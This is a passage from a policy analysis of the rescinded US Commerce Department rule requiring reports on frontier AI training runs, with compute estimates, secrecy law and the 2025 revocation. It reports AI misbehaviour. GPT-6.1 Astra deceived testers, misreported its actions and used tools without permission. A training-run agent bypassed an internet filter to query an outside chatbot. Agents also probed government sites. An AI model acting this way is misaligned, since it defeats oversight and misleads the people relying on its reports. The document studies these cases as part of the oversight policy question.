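| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and duration | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 5.2 × 10^25 | Model size and data; preliminary | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with similar models; speculative | 1.5 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, duration and company statements | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 5 × 10^26 | Scaled up from Grok-3 | 5 |

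Only the two xAI models are clearly above the threshold, and xAI finished and released both. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have had to report it.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth on 5 April 2025, along with two smaller models that it released immediately. In the announcement, which Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta described Behemoth as "still training" but already better than GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests.

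Meta postponed the release of Behemoth from April to June, and then to the autumn or later, because its engineers were struggling to improve it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the news site Capital Brief. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta had never publicly committed to a date and did not comment. On 14 July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model, had delayed its release because of poor internal performance, and was considering abandoning it, according to *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* (2025), an article by the technology site Analytics India Magazine.

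If the Times was right, Meta shelved the Behemoth model rather than abandoning its training run. Lockwood, who keeps online notes on large models, writes that Meta "aborted" Behemoth, which could mean either.

Meta had disclosed enough to allow a fairly good estimate of the run's size. Behemoth has about 2 trillion parameters but uses only 288 billion of them for any one token, and Lockwood records that Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. The total is therefore roughly

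6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.2 × 10^25 operations,

which matches Epoch AI's figure. Meta would have needed about 58 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning could have made up the difference only if it had taken almost as many operations as pretraining.

The estimate may be somewhat low. In September 2025 Epoch AI wrote that Behemoth used more than three times as many operations as GPT-4, which implies more than 6.3 × 10^25. Even so, Meta probably had no duty to notify BIS. The 32,000 chips that Lockwood lists would not have triggered the cluster duty either. If they were H100s, their combined peak speed was about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of the cluster threshold. Meta might have had to report a larger cluster that included them, but that report would not have identified the run.

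If Meta had planned a run above the threshold, though, BIS could have learned of it months before the public did through the April announcement. But it would not have learned of the trouble before the public, because the July notice was due on the 15th, the day after the Times report, and the draft rule did not require BIS to ask whether a company still meant to release a model.

The press also explained the failure in more detail than answers on BIS's required topics would have. According to Analytics India Magazine, the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed Meta's decisions, partway through the run, to change how the model assigned tokens to its specialised parts and to switch from public web data to data from its own crawler. SemiAnalysis also thought Meta had lacked the tests to see that one of its design choices would not work for a reasoning model. These are claims by outside analysts,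 and Meta may dispute them.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the only one of these runs the government may have heard about in advance. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and probably trained it from May to September 2024. BIS's compulsory survey went out about three months before the probable start of training, and OpenAI was an obvious recipient. A company planning to use tens of thousands of chips that spring would very likely have had a plan to report. Commerce kept the answers confidential, so it is unknown whether OpenAI described this run.

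Its size is harder to establish than Behemoth's. The figure of 6.4 × 10^25 operations is an estimate from test scores, and when Epoch AI tried that method on models whose operation counts it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because the method infers operations from performance, it also underestimates the size of runs that produced disappointing models.

Epoch AI's hardware estimate gives a different answer. The table uses Epoch AI's lower figures (40,000 chips for 90 days) and upper figures (100,000 chips for 165 days), multiplied by an H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Each total is then reduced to the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Denain and Wu assume a share of 15 to 35%. The table also includes 57%, the share implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 (246 million H100-hours for about 5 × 10^26 operations).

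| Share of peak speed achieved | 40,000 chips for 90 days | 100,000 chips for 165 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 35% | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| 57% | 1.8 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^26 |

Only the combination that uses the lowest value for every input falls below the threshold. The midpoints, 70,000 chips for about 128 days at 25% of peak speed, give 1.9 × 10^26. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* records that Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" after GPT-4. If he meant operations, the target was about 2.1 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 was therefore probably reportable, but the evidence is indirect and only OpenAI has a reliable count.

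If the rule had been in force, OpenAI would have had to include the run in its notice of 15 April 2024, and in its January notice if it had settled its plans by then. BIS would have known that a very large model was coming ten months before customers could use it. The rule was meant mainly to give this kind of early notice, and in this case it probably would have.

The rule would not have revealed that the GPT-4.5 run had disappointed anyone. Lockwood calls the model a failure, but OpenAI completed the run and sold the result, so its filings would have looked the same as those for a success. BIS wanted to measure the industry's capacity, but none of its four topics covered how a model compared with its developer's expectations.

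OpenAI later described some of the difficulties. Tootoonchian said that no single cluster had enough computing power, so the company had to train the model across several. He also said that the next tenfold increase would require systems better able to survive hardware faults. An official studying industrial capacity would have found this information useful, and OpenAI made it public without being legally required to.

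### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose its actions (as cited in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The New York Times also reported that the model had failed to meet safety standards (as cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

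The model handled complex tasks without human help better than earlier models did, according to *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. But it also carried on with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that could be dangerous. *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that Jain said the model was less inclined to avoid tasks. The order's language about evading human control was meant for this kind of system, which gives up less often and also exceeds its instructions.

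OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and gave no new release date. 24 Chasa reports that the company plans to use the same base model, meaning the model before its later training, for future GPT-6 models. A file that recorded Astra only as "cancelled" would therefore have misled officials.

No public estimate of its operations appears to exist. The nearest figure for a 2026 model comes from a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, who estimated about 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and another model nicknamed Spud. This is an informed guess about hardware, not a measurement. The commenter assumed chips with a combined peak of 4 × 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, running for three months at 40% of that speed, which gives about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

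If OpenAI's base model was of similar size, its pretraining would have been about 13 times the reporting threshold. Whether GPT-6.1 Astra had its own reportable run is less certain, because the draft left unclear whether later training belongs to the same run. If OpenAI counted the later training separately, that stage would have been reportable only if it used more than about 8% as many operations as pretraining. At DeepSeek's ratio for R1-Zero, 3.75%, it would have used about 4.9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold.

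Even for a reportable run, the rule would have been slow. The next notice after OpenAI's announcement was due on 15 October. If BIS had sent its questions that day, OpenAI would have had until 14 November to answer, 47 days after the announcement. An earlier filing could have covered the model's training, but not tests that OpenAI had yet to run.

The answers might still have been useful, because newspaper readers learned only that the model was more deceptive, not how much more, in which tests, or who had access to the weights. The draft rule covered test results and the security of the weights, so BIS could have obtained those details. Developers usually publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, when they release the model, so they have no such occasion to publish test results for a model they shelve.

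### The run OpenAI stopped after 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September, OpenAI had announced that it would pause other training of its most capable models that involved tool use, along with evaluations and ordinary operation in which those models used tools.

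The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) gives a different reason for the wider pause, linking it to incidents that summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. 24 Chasa reports that the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI's decision to shelve that model was separate.

No public estimate of the stopped run's size appears to exist, and OpenAI's description is not enough to tell whether the run exceeded the threshold. The agent was using tools during training, which suggests reinforcement learning. That training could have added only a small amount of computation to a model OpenAI had already pretrained.

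If the run was large enough and the July notice included it, the next notice would have been due in October, 25 days after the incident and 20 days after OpenAI's announcement. As with any paused run, that notice could have listed it unchanged or left it out, depending on when OpenAI expected to resume. BIS could have learned more by asking, but the public announcement, rather than the notice, would have prompted it to ask.

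The rule also did not cover OpenAI's pause in evaluations and ordinary operation, because neither is training. Officials would therefore have learned of only part of the company's response from a notice about training runs. A finished model that can reach the internet may be as hard to contain as one still in training.

OpenAI spoke publicly about both of its 2026 decisions, while Meta did not comment on Behemoth. A company may gain credit for saying that it stopped for safety reasons, but it has good reason to keep quiet about a weak model. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern. If this one holds, compulsory reports would be most useful for runs that fail on performance, though Behemoth was too small for the rule to require one.

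### What the estimates imply for a threshold based on operations

The rule would have missed most leading models, even for some time after BIS published the draft. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times GPT-4's operations, or less than 6.3 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

A notice based on the size of single runs could also have suggested that OpenAI was doing less when it was doing much more. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with fewer operations than GPT-4.5 partly because competition left no time to apply the newer methods at full scale. Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explained that experiments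 take so much of that money because a developer wants to be sure its methods are right before it pays for a long pretraining run. Many bad ideas therefore fail in experiments too small to require a report.

By 2026 the threshold had the opposite weakness. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations and projected how many models would exceed that level over time. The figures below are cumulative.

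| Date | Cautious projection | Middle projection | Fast-growth projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's figures are projections from May 2025, not a count. They leave out models that developers never revealed and treat a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. An agency collecting reports under the draft rule could therefore have received notices for more runs than these figures suggest, including some that were never made public.

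Outsiders have also found it harder to track the size of training runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run, although it estimated that training operations for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run in September 2026 would have been about 13 times the size of Grok-3, or roughly 6 × 10^27 operations. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer publish enough to show it. Leaks and company statements have not supplied the totals, but BIS could have settled the question by asking the companies for them.

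Faster hardware weakens the quarterly timetable too. By November 2026, the largest known data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 15 to 35% of peak speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two to five days, so a developer could plan, start and abandon such a run many times between notices. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4 each month by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 47 runs at the reporting threshold.

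A lower threshold would have covered the 2024 and 2025 cases. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, and Behemoth and GPT-4.5 would both have been well above that. In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. Seven American companies made 26 of the 33: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. BIS was prepared for reports from 15 companies, so it could have handled seven.

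A lower threshold would have brought in more reports on routine work, since large experiments would also have crossed it, and the number of reports would have grown every year. BIS would then have had to raise the threshold repeatedly to keep the volume manageable, each time excluding some models as capable as those it had previously covered.

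## Who would have learned what the reports said?

If OpenAI had sent BIS the test results behind its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, almost nobody outside the government would have seen them. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which BIS used to demand answers from companies, also makes it a crime to publish those answers without authorization. It is less clear who inside the government could have read them, because the statute does not address this directly.

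### The secrecy clause

Section 705(d), as printed in the U.S. Code, covers any information that the President deems confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential. Nobody may publish or disclose it, even if the public would benefit from knowing, unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense".

The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, would have both overseen the collection of the reports and decided whether the public could see them. The Secretary of Commerce held the power to make that decision under Executive Order 13603 but had delegated it to the Under Secretary, as BIS explained in the 2015 rule that set out its survey procedures.

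BIS's survey regulations (15 CFR 702.3) treat everything a company submits in response to a survey as confidential, and BIS promised the same for the AI reports in the preamble to its draft rule. But a quarterly notice might not have counted as a response to a survey, because the company would have sent it before BIS asked any questions. A company could have removed the doubt by requesting confidentiality in each email.

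"Confidential" in these regulations does not mean classified. The label alone would not have limited the reports to officials with security clearances.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the secrecy clause faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer, a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. In both cases, prison is the main deterrent. The clause applies to "any person", which read literally could include a journalist who printed a leaked report, although the First Amendment would make that prosecution very hard to win. The clause would not have stopped a developer from publishing its own report.

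### Freedom of Information Act requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a competitor, request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Two of the Act's nine exemptions could have covered the AI reports.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from someone else. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its surveys of the chip industry, which also rest on section 705, relies on this exemption. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too. Training plans and security measures would easily have met that test. A finding that a model had deceived its testers is less obviously commercial, but it affects what the model is worth, so it would probably have qualified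 as well.

Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires an agency to withhold. According to a Department of Justice guide, courts look for this requirement in the words of the statute, not in an agency's interpretation of it, so BIS's promises to companies would not have determined whether the exemption applied. The Department of Commerce's *Exemption 3 Statutes*, an undated list, includes the Defense Production Act's section on foreign investment but not section 705(d).

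The omission may mean only that Commerce had never needed to rely on the clause. The list does include a provision of the Export Administration Act that kept licence applications secret unless the Secretary found that releasing them was in the national interest. Two federal appeals courts accepted that provision as grounds for withholding under Exemption 3, and section 705(d) has much the same structure. A company's request for confidentiality would have strengthened the case for withholding, because the protection then applies whether or not an official agrees to it. BIS wrote in 2015 that such requests were probably redundant, but they might have mattered in a lawsuit.

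Congress has protected similar information in other laws. Companies must notify the government before large mergers, a close parallel to giving notice of planned training runs. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2025) cites a 2024 decision that accepted the secrecy of merger notices. Agencies relied on that protection 46 times in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Department's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*. Commerce relied 28 times on a separate provision covering information from chip companies.

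A request for BIS's blank questionnaire would have had a better chance than a request for the answers. BIS wrote the questions, so it could not have claimed they came from a company. The Federal Register notice also directs readers to a government website that holds BIS's earlier surveys. The list of companies BIS surveyed is a harder case because, although BIS compiled it too, releasing it would have shown which companies the government believed were planning very large models.

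### Which other agencies could have read a report?

The order required companies to inform "the Federal Government", not BIS alone, but neither the order nor the draft rule listed the agencies that would receive the reports. Commerce had to consult other departments about the thresholds, but that did not mean sharing the reports with them.

BIS's practice suggests that it could have shared the reports with other agencies. According to a supporting document for an earlier survey, BIS normally carries out its assessments in partnership with the Defense Department or other agencies. In the form for one such survey, the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, BIS promised not to share answers with "any non-government entity, other than in aggregate form", which left it free to share them within the government. The survey was also meant to help its partner, the Defense Security Service, oversee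 security at contractors' sites, which would have been difficult without the answers.

Section 705 offers some support for sharing, because its rule against asking for data that a federal agency already has would achieve little if agencies could not share their data with one another. However, BIS wrote in 2015 that a survey may ask for information another agency has if BIS cannot get access to it.

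The history of the clause is more ambiguous. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred disclosure of data collected by the Office of Price Stabilization "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. It removed the paragraph in 1992. One could argue that Congress mentioned other agencies there because the general clause did not cover them. But the paragraph shows that Congress could use the word "disclosed" to include giving information to another agency. BIS's long practice of working with partners makes it more likely that the general clause did not cover other agencies, though a company could have contested that reading.

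The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up within NIST to evaluate advanced models, could have used the reports to compare a developer's red-team results with its own tests, or to learn which behaviour to look for in the next model. The draft rule did not mention the institute. BIS could probably have passed it a report on the same basis as it shared survey answers with the Defense Department, but no rule would have required BIS to do so. The institute depended on companies' voluntary cooperation to test their models.

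### Could Congress have demanded them?

Section 705(d) has no exception for Congress, though the deleted paragraph on price data had one. A company could have argued that Congress left the exception out on purpose. Lawyers for a congressional committee would have answered that a general ban on disclosure does not apply to Congress unless the statute says so. They could also have noted that the Freedom of Information Act states that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

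A congressional committee could have subpoenaed the reports, but BIS might well have first offered a private briefing that left out company names. Companies would have had reason to worry about anything more detailed, because the Constitution protects what members of Congress say in debate. A member who described a report on the House floor could not have been prosecuted for it.

### What officials could have done about a stopped run

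If a company had already stopped a dangerous run, officials would have wanted to make sure that nobody could steal the saved weights, that the company did not resume training without fixing the problem, and that other developers did not repeat the mistake. The draft rule would only have let them ask questions, so they would have needed another source of legal authority to do more.

| Power | Possible use after a run stopped | Main limit |
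|---|---|---|
| Section 705, Defense Production Act | Inspect records and premises, or question staff under oath | Produces information only |
| Section 706, same Act | Seek a court order against a company that hid the run | Covers breaches of the Act, not dangerous training |
| Title I, same Act | Put defence orders ahead of the company's own use of its chips | Meant to secure supplies, not to stop research |
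| Title III, same Act | Pay for defences or better security | Depends on funding and willing companies |
| Export controls | Require a licence to send the weights or technology abroad | No effect on use inside the company at home |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with a foreign buyer or customer | Requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest |

The inspection power is the most relevant of these. The draft rule did not use it, but BIS's existing regulations repeat it, so BIS could have sent staff to examine the records of a stopped run after defining the purpose of the inquiry. Whether "property" includes a file of model weights is untested. BIS could not have used the Act's requisition power to seize the file, because that power expired in the 1950s.

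Title I comes closest to a power to halt a training run, since a large enough defence order could occupy the chips a company needed. But a President who used it for that purpose could have been accused of using the order as a pretext, and the company could have resumed training once it had filled the order.

Officials could also have used a report in the less forceful ways that BIS described in its Federal Register notice. After the run described earlier, in which a half-trained model deceived its testers, they could have advised the military to examine the developer's other models before relying on them, and they could have funded research on detecting deception.

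Warning other developers might have been the most useful response, especially if the behaviour came from a training method that several companies were adopting. But section 705(d) would have restricted disclosure. The Under Secretary could have allowed it by finding that secrecy harmed national defence, and BIS's argument that military suppliers would depend on these models would have supported that finding. Otherwise, BIS could have issued a general warning without naming the company, but it would have had to leave out most of the useful details.

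### Does secrecy make reports more candid?

BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* argues that confidentiality encourages companies to supply useful information and makes the information more reliable. The reports would have been compulsory, so this argument matters most where a company could choose how much to disclose. Companies often could have chosen this for abandoned runs, because the draft did not specify whether a half-trained model counted as "developed" or which tests were relevant. A developer that expected its answers to reach the press would have read those terms as narrowly as possible.

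Secrecy also protects the public, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a weapon, or of how a company guards its weights, could be used to do harm. Confidentiality is especially important for cloud providers, because under BIS's regulations a non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering. A provider might have had to reveal information it had promised a customer to keep secret.

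But companies would still have had reasons to hold back information even if the reports were kept from the public, because the government is itself a customer. BIS tells companies that their answers to its usual surveys will not affect their eligibility for government funding, and that it uses their forecasts only for statistical purposes. It planned, however, to use the AI reports to judge whether particular models were fit for defence work, so a developer that admitted that its model was deceptive could have lost business. Section 705 also offers no immunity of its own to staff who incriminate themselves, because Congress removed that clause in 1970.

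Secrecy would have hurt people who had no other source for this information. Researchers who study why models deceive would not have known that a striking example existed. Rivals might have spent months on a method that had already failed. The public could not have judged whether BIS was acting on the reports, or even reading them. Regularly publishing totals while keeping individual reports confidential would have met part of this objection without exposing trade secrets.

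### Could BIS have published totals?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had plenty of precedent for publishing totals. It has published the results of most of its industry assessments. It released the data from its space industry study only in aggregated form, and it promised recipients of another survey that no public use of their answers would name them or reveal proprietary information.

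Section 705(d) does not mention totals, so this practice rests on BIS's view that a figure that identifies nobody does not disclose anyone's information. Congress endorsed the industry studies in 2003 without changing the secrecy clause, which suggests that it accepted the practice. Another secrecy clause in the same title of the U.S. Code, *Exemption from disclosure*, explicitly allows officials to publish anonymised data where that serves national security.

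Because the frontier AI industry is so small, rivals could have narrowed down which company a BIS announcement described, even if it gave no name. If only three companies had reported in a given year and BIS had announced that one of them had stopped a run for safety reasons, each of the other two could have ruled itself out, leaving two candidates. With 15 companies reporting, the most BIS expected, a rival would have had 14 candidates, though press reports and staff gossip would soon have shortened the list.

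BIS could have reduced this risk by publishing once a year, after a delay, and giving ranges instead of exact numbers. Statistical agencies commonly withhold any figure based on fewer than three respondents, and BIS could have set a higher minimum. It would have had to calculate the totals itself, because its regulations treat a company that supplies only totals as having failed to answer.

Even a few figures would have been useful: how many training runs companies had notified BIS about, how many they had finished, and how many they had stopped because of the model's behaviour. BIS could have counted the notices under the draft rule as written, but it would have had to require companies to report stopped runs before it could count those.

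## What did the rescission of January 2025 end?

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. By then BIS had collected answers to its survey but had not finished the quarterly reporting rule. The revocation withdrew the president's instruction to the Commerce Department but left in place most of the legal authority for questioning companies.

### Two orders in four days

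Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked a long list of Biden's actions. Executive Order 14110 is the 59th item on the list. Trump later put the total at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not undo what agencies had done under it, so Trump also ordered reviews. Executive Order 14148 told his domestic and economic policy directors to review all federal actions taken under the orders it revoked and to "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. Three days later, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a separate review for AI. The President's science, AI and national security advisers had to identify any action taken under Biden's order that might conflict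 with a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, or propose doing so. If the changes could not be made immediately, they had to offer every available exemption in the meantime.

The draft rule clearly fell within this second review, and the 2024 survey probably did too. The order did not settle what would happen to either. Its policy statement gives national security as one purpose of AI dominance, and BIS had defended the draft on national security grounds, so an official who wanted to keep the rule could have argued that it served the new policy.

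### The reasons the administration gave

Executive Order 14148 gives no reason related to AI for the revocation. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". The administration made its argument about AI on 23 January in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It objected to "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", and to burdensome requirements that would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. The fact sheet also attributes the revocation of Biden's order to the order Trump signed that day, although he had already revoked it three days earlier.

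The reporting duty was presumably among the burdens the White House had in mind. The argument is weak as a complaint about paperwork, because reporting would have cost little compared with a single frontier run. It is harder to dismiss as a complaint about government control, because a government that holds a list of every planned run is better placed to demand a say in which runs go ahead. The draft gave BIS no such say, so this was an objection to what might have followed.

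The administration held to this position in the action plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. The plan came out in July 2025 and, TIME reported, recommended that agencies revise or repeal regulations that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment".

### What stopped and what survived

| Item | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| The instruction to make companies report | Ended |
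| The interim thresholds for models and clusters | Ended |
| Quarterly notices to BIS | Never began |
| The draft rule | Still a draft, without one of the three legal authorities it cited |
| Answers to the 2024 survey | Neither order told BIS to discard them |
| Section 705 and BIS's power to use it | Unchanged |
| The emergency declaration on malicious cyber activity | Unchanged |

A president cannot revoke section 705, because Congress enacted it. Executive Order 14148 also expressly preserves any authority "granted by law" to a department, and it did not revoke Obama's 2012 order, which delegated the power to Commerce. BIS could therefore have sent developers a new compulsory survey on 21 January without a further presidential order, but it no longer had an instruction to do so.

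The draft rule was in a similar position. Its authority line, as reproduced by AGORA, cites the Defense Production Act, Obama's order and Biden's order, and the first two gave BIS enough authority on their own. But BIS had presented the whole proposal, starting with the summary of its Federal Register notice, as a way of carrying out Biden's order. To issue a final rule, BIS would have had to replace much of that explanation. It would also have been wise to invite comments again, since a court can strike down a rule if the public had no fair chance to respond to the agency's actual reasons.

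The 2024 answers remained subject to section 705's secrecy clause, which has no end date. They are nearly useless as a guide to current plans, because a developer surveyed in early 2024 would since have finished or dropped almost everything it described. An official with access to the answers could still use them to look for abandoned runs, by comparing the runs companies were planning in early 2024 with the models they later released, then using section 705 to ask about any runs that never led to a release. This would require no new rule and would involve only a small number of companies.

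Trump had to report the revocation to Congress because Biden's order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, he wrote that the emergency "remains in effect". Commerce's proposal on foreign cloud customers relied on emergency powers, so its legal basis remained in force, as did section 705.

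### What happened to the draft rule

Federal agencies regularly publish their planned regulations, sorted by stage, in the Unified Agenda. The last agenda of the Biden administration listed the draft rule (RIN 0694-AJ55, docket number BIS-2024-0047) at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). BIS was therefore past the proposal and intended to issue a final version.

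The reporting rule remained on BIS's regulatory agenda under Trump. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (September 2025) reproduces the new administration's first agenda, which lists the rule at the same stage as before. The agenda also lists BIS's other major AI rule from the Biden years, which controlled exports of advanced chips, for removal under the title "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". BIS had announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the chip rule, according to *B-337935* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

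That is weak evidence of support. An agenda entry commits an agency to nothing, and BIS had a practical reason to treat the two differently. The chip rule already had legal force, so companies needed to know whether to obey it, whereas BIS could ignore a draft indefinitely without consequence because it binds nobody. The proposal on foreign cloud customers, which was also at the final stage in the Biden agenda, is missing from Export Compliance Daily's selection of entries for 2025. That may mean BIS had dropped it, moved it to a long-term list or handed it to another office.

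The evidence for 2026 is weaker. The next agenda went online on 3 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda*. A law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists Commerce rules that are pending, postponed, completed or withdrawn. The AI reporting rule does not appear, but the firm covers only rules that affect international trade, so it could easily have left out a reporting duty for domestic developers.

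As of February 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a third-party index that uses Commerce's internal docket number, listed only one Federal Register document for the rule, the original proposal. BIS therefore appears to have published neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal in the 13 months after the revocation. No formal withdrawal has come to light since, so the proposed rule is best described as dormant.

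### Did BIS question developers again?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) emphasises priorities other than the reporting requirement: export enforcement, new rules to limit Chinese access to American cars, telecoms networks, drones and data centres, and a record number of Section 232 investigations, which examine whether imports threaten national security. It discusses AI as a technology in which America's adversaries hope to lead.

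The lack of any announced survey after the rescission is only weak evidence that BIS stopped asking developers for information. BIS could have sent another survey without announcing it, and the answers would have been confidential. The public learned of the 2024 survey because the Secretary of Commerce chose to talk about it, and an administration that had just condemned such requirements would have had little reason to announce a new one.

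### The arguments for and against

Published reactions focused on the change in AI policy as a whole. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (2025), written the day after the second order, treats the repeal as the foundation for the administration's broader approach. The more specific arguments about reporting appeared a few months earlier in comments on the draft rule, and they show fairly clearly what each side gained or lost.

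The revocation ended a policy that critics such as Omaar and Mehra thought used the wrong trigger or the wrong statute. The trade associations had wanted fewer reports, handled more securely, and the revocation went further by removing the prospect of any reports. It spared companies the cost of reporting but left the design questions unresolved for the next attempt.

MIRI, METR and the Future of Life Institute lost a rule they had wanted BIS to strengthen. IAPS, on the same side of the debate, had recommended a voluntary channel through which company staff and third parties could report concerns to BIS. BIS could have opened one immediately after the revocation, because nobody needs a legal order to volunteer information.

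### How much information was lost?

Suppose BIS had issued the final rule in January 2025 and it had taken effect in February. Seven quarterly notices would have fallen due between 15 April 2025 and 15 October 2026. Together they would have covered training from January 2025 onwards, along with plans reaching to 15 April 2027. With 15 companies reporting, the most BIS expected, that comes to

7 × 15 = 105 notices,

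plus the answers to BIS's questions. If only seven companies had reported, the number would have been 49. On BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year, the industry saved about 8,750 hours of work over those seven quarters, worth roughly $4.4 million at $500 an hour.

The revocation came just before the period the reporting threshold was designed to cover. About four weeks later, in February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI identified as trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's middle projection is that about 30 models worldwide will have passed that level by the start of 2027. American developers probably account for most of them, so BIS would have received advance notice of perhaps a couple of dozen runs, as well as any large runs that never led to a public model.

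The April 2025 notice would have come too late to warn of Grok-3, though it could have covered Grok 4, which xAI released that July. The later notices would have covered the period in which OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra, and the last would have been due less than a month after OpenAI stopped its run in September 2026. The notices would have been less informative about runs that companies abandoned. By comparing each of the seven quarterly notices with the one before, BIS would have had six chances to notice that a planned run had disappeared, and would then have had to ask why.

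Seven notices is also the highest estimate, because it assumes that the Trump administration would have enforced the rule. Its handling of the chip export rule suggests otherwise. BIS finished that rule in January 2025 and stopped enforcing it on 13 May. If BIS had stopped enforcing the reporting rule on the same day, only the 15 April notice would have fallen due. Companies would have had 30 days to answer BIS's first questions, so even if BIS had sent them the day the notices arrived, the answers would not have been due until 15 May.

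The comparison is imperfect, since the chip rule restricted what companies could sell abroad and the reporting rule only required them to report information. An administration indifferent to the reports might have let them continue, much as it left the draft on its agenda. But Executive Order 14179 told agencies to grant exemptions before they had finished rescinding a rule, and companies that objected to reporting would have had good reason to ask for one. The revocation probably deprived the government of between one and seven rounds of notices.

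## What does the US government learn about training runs now?

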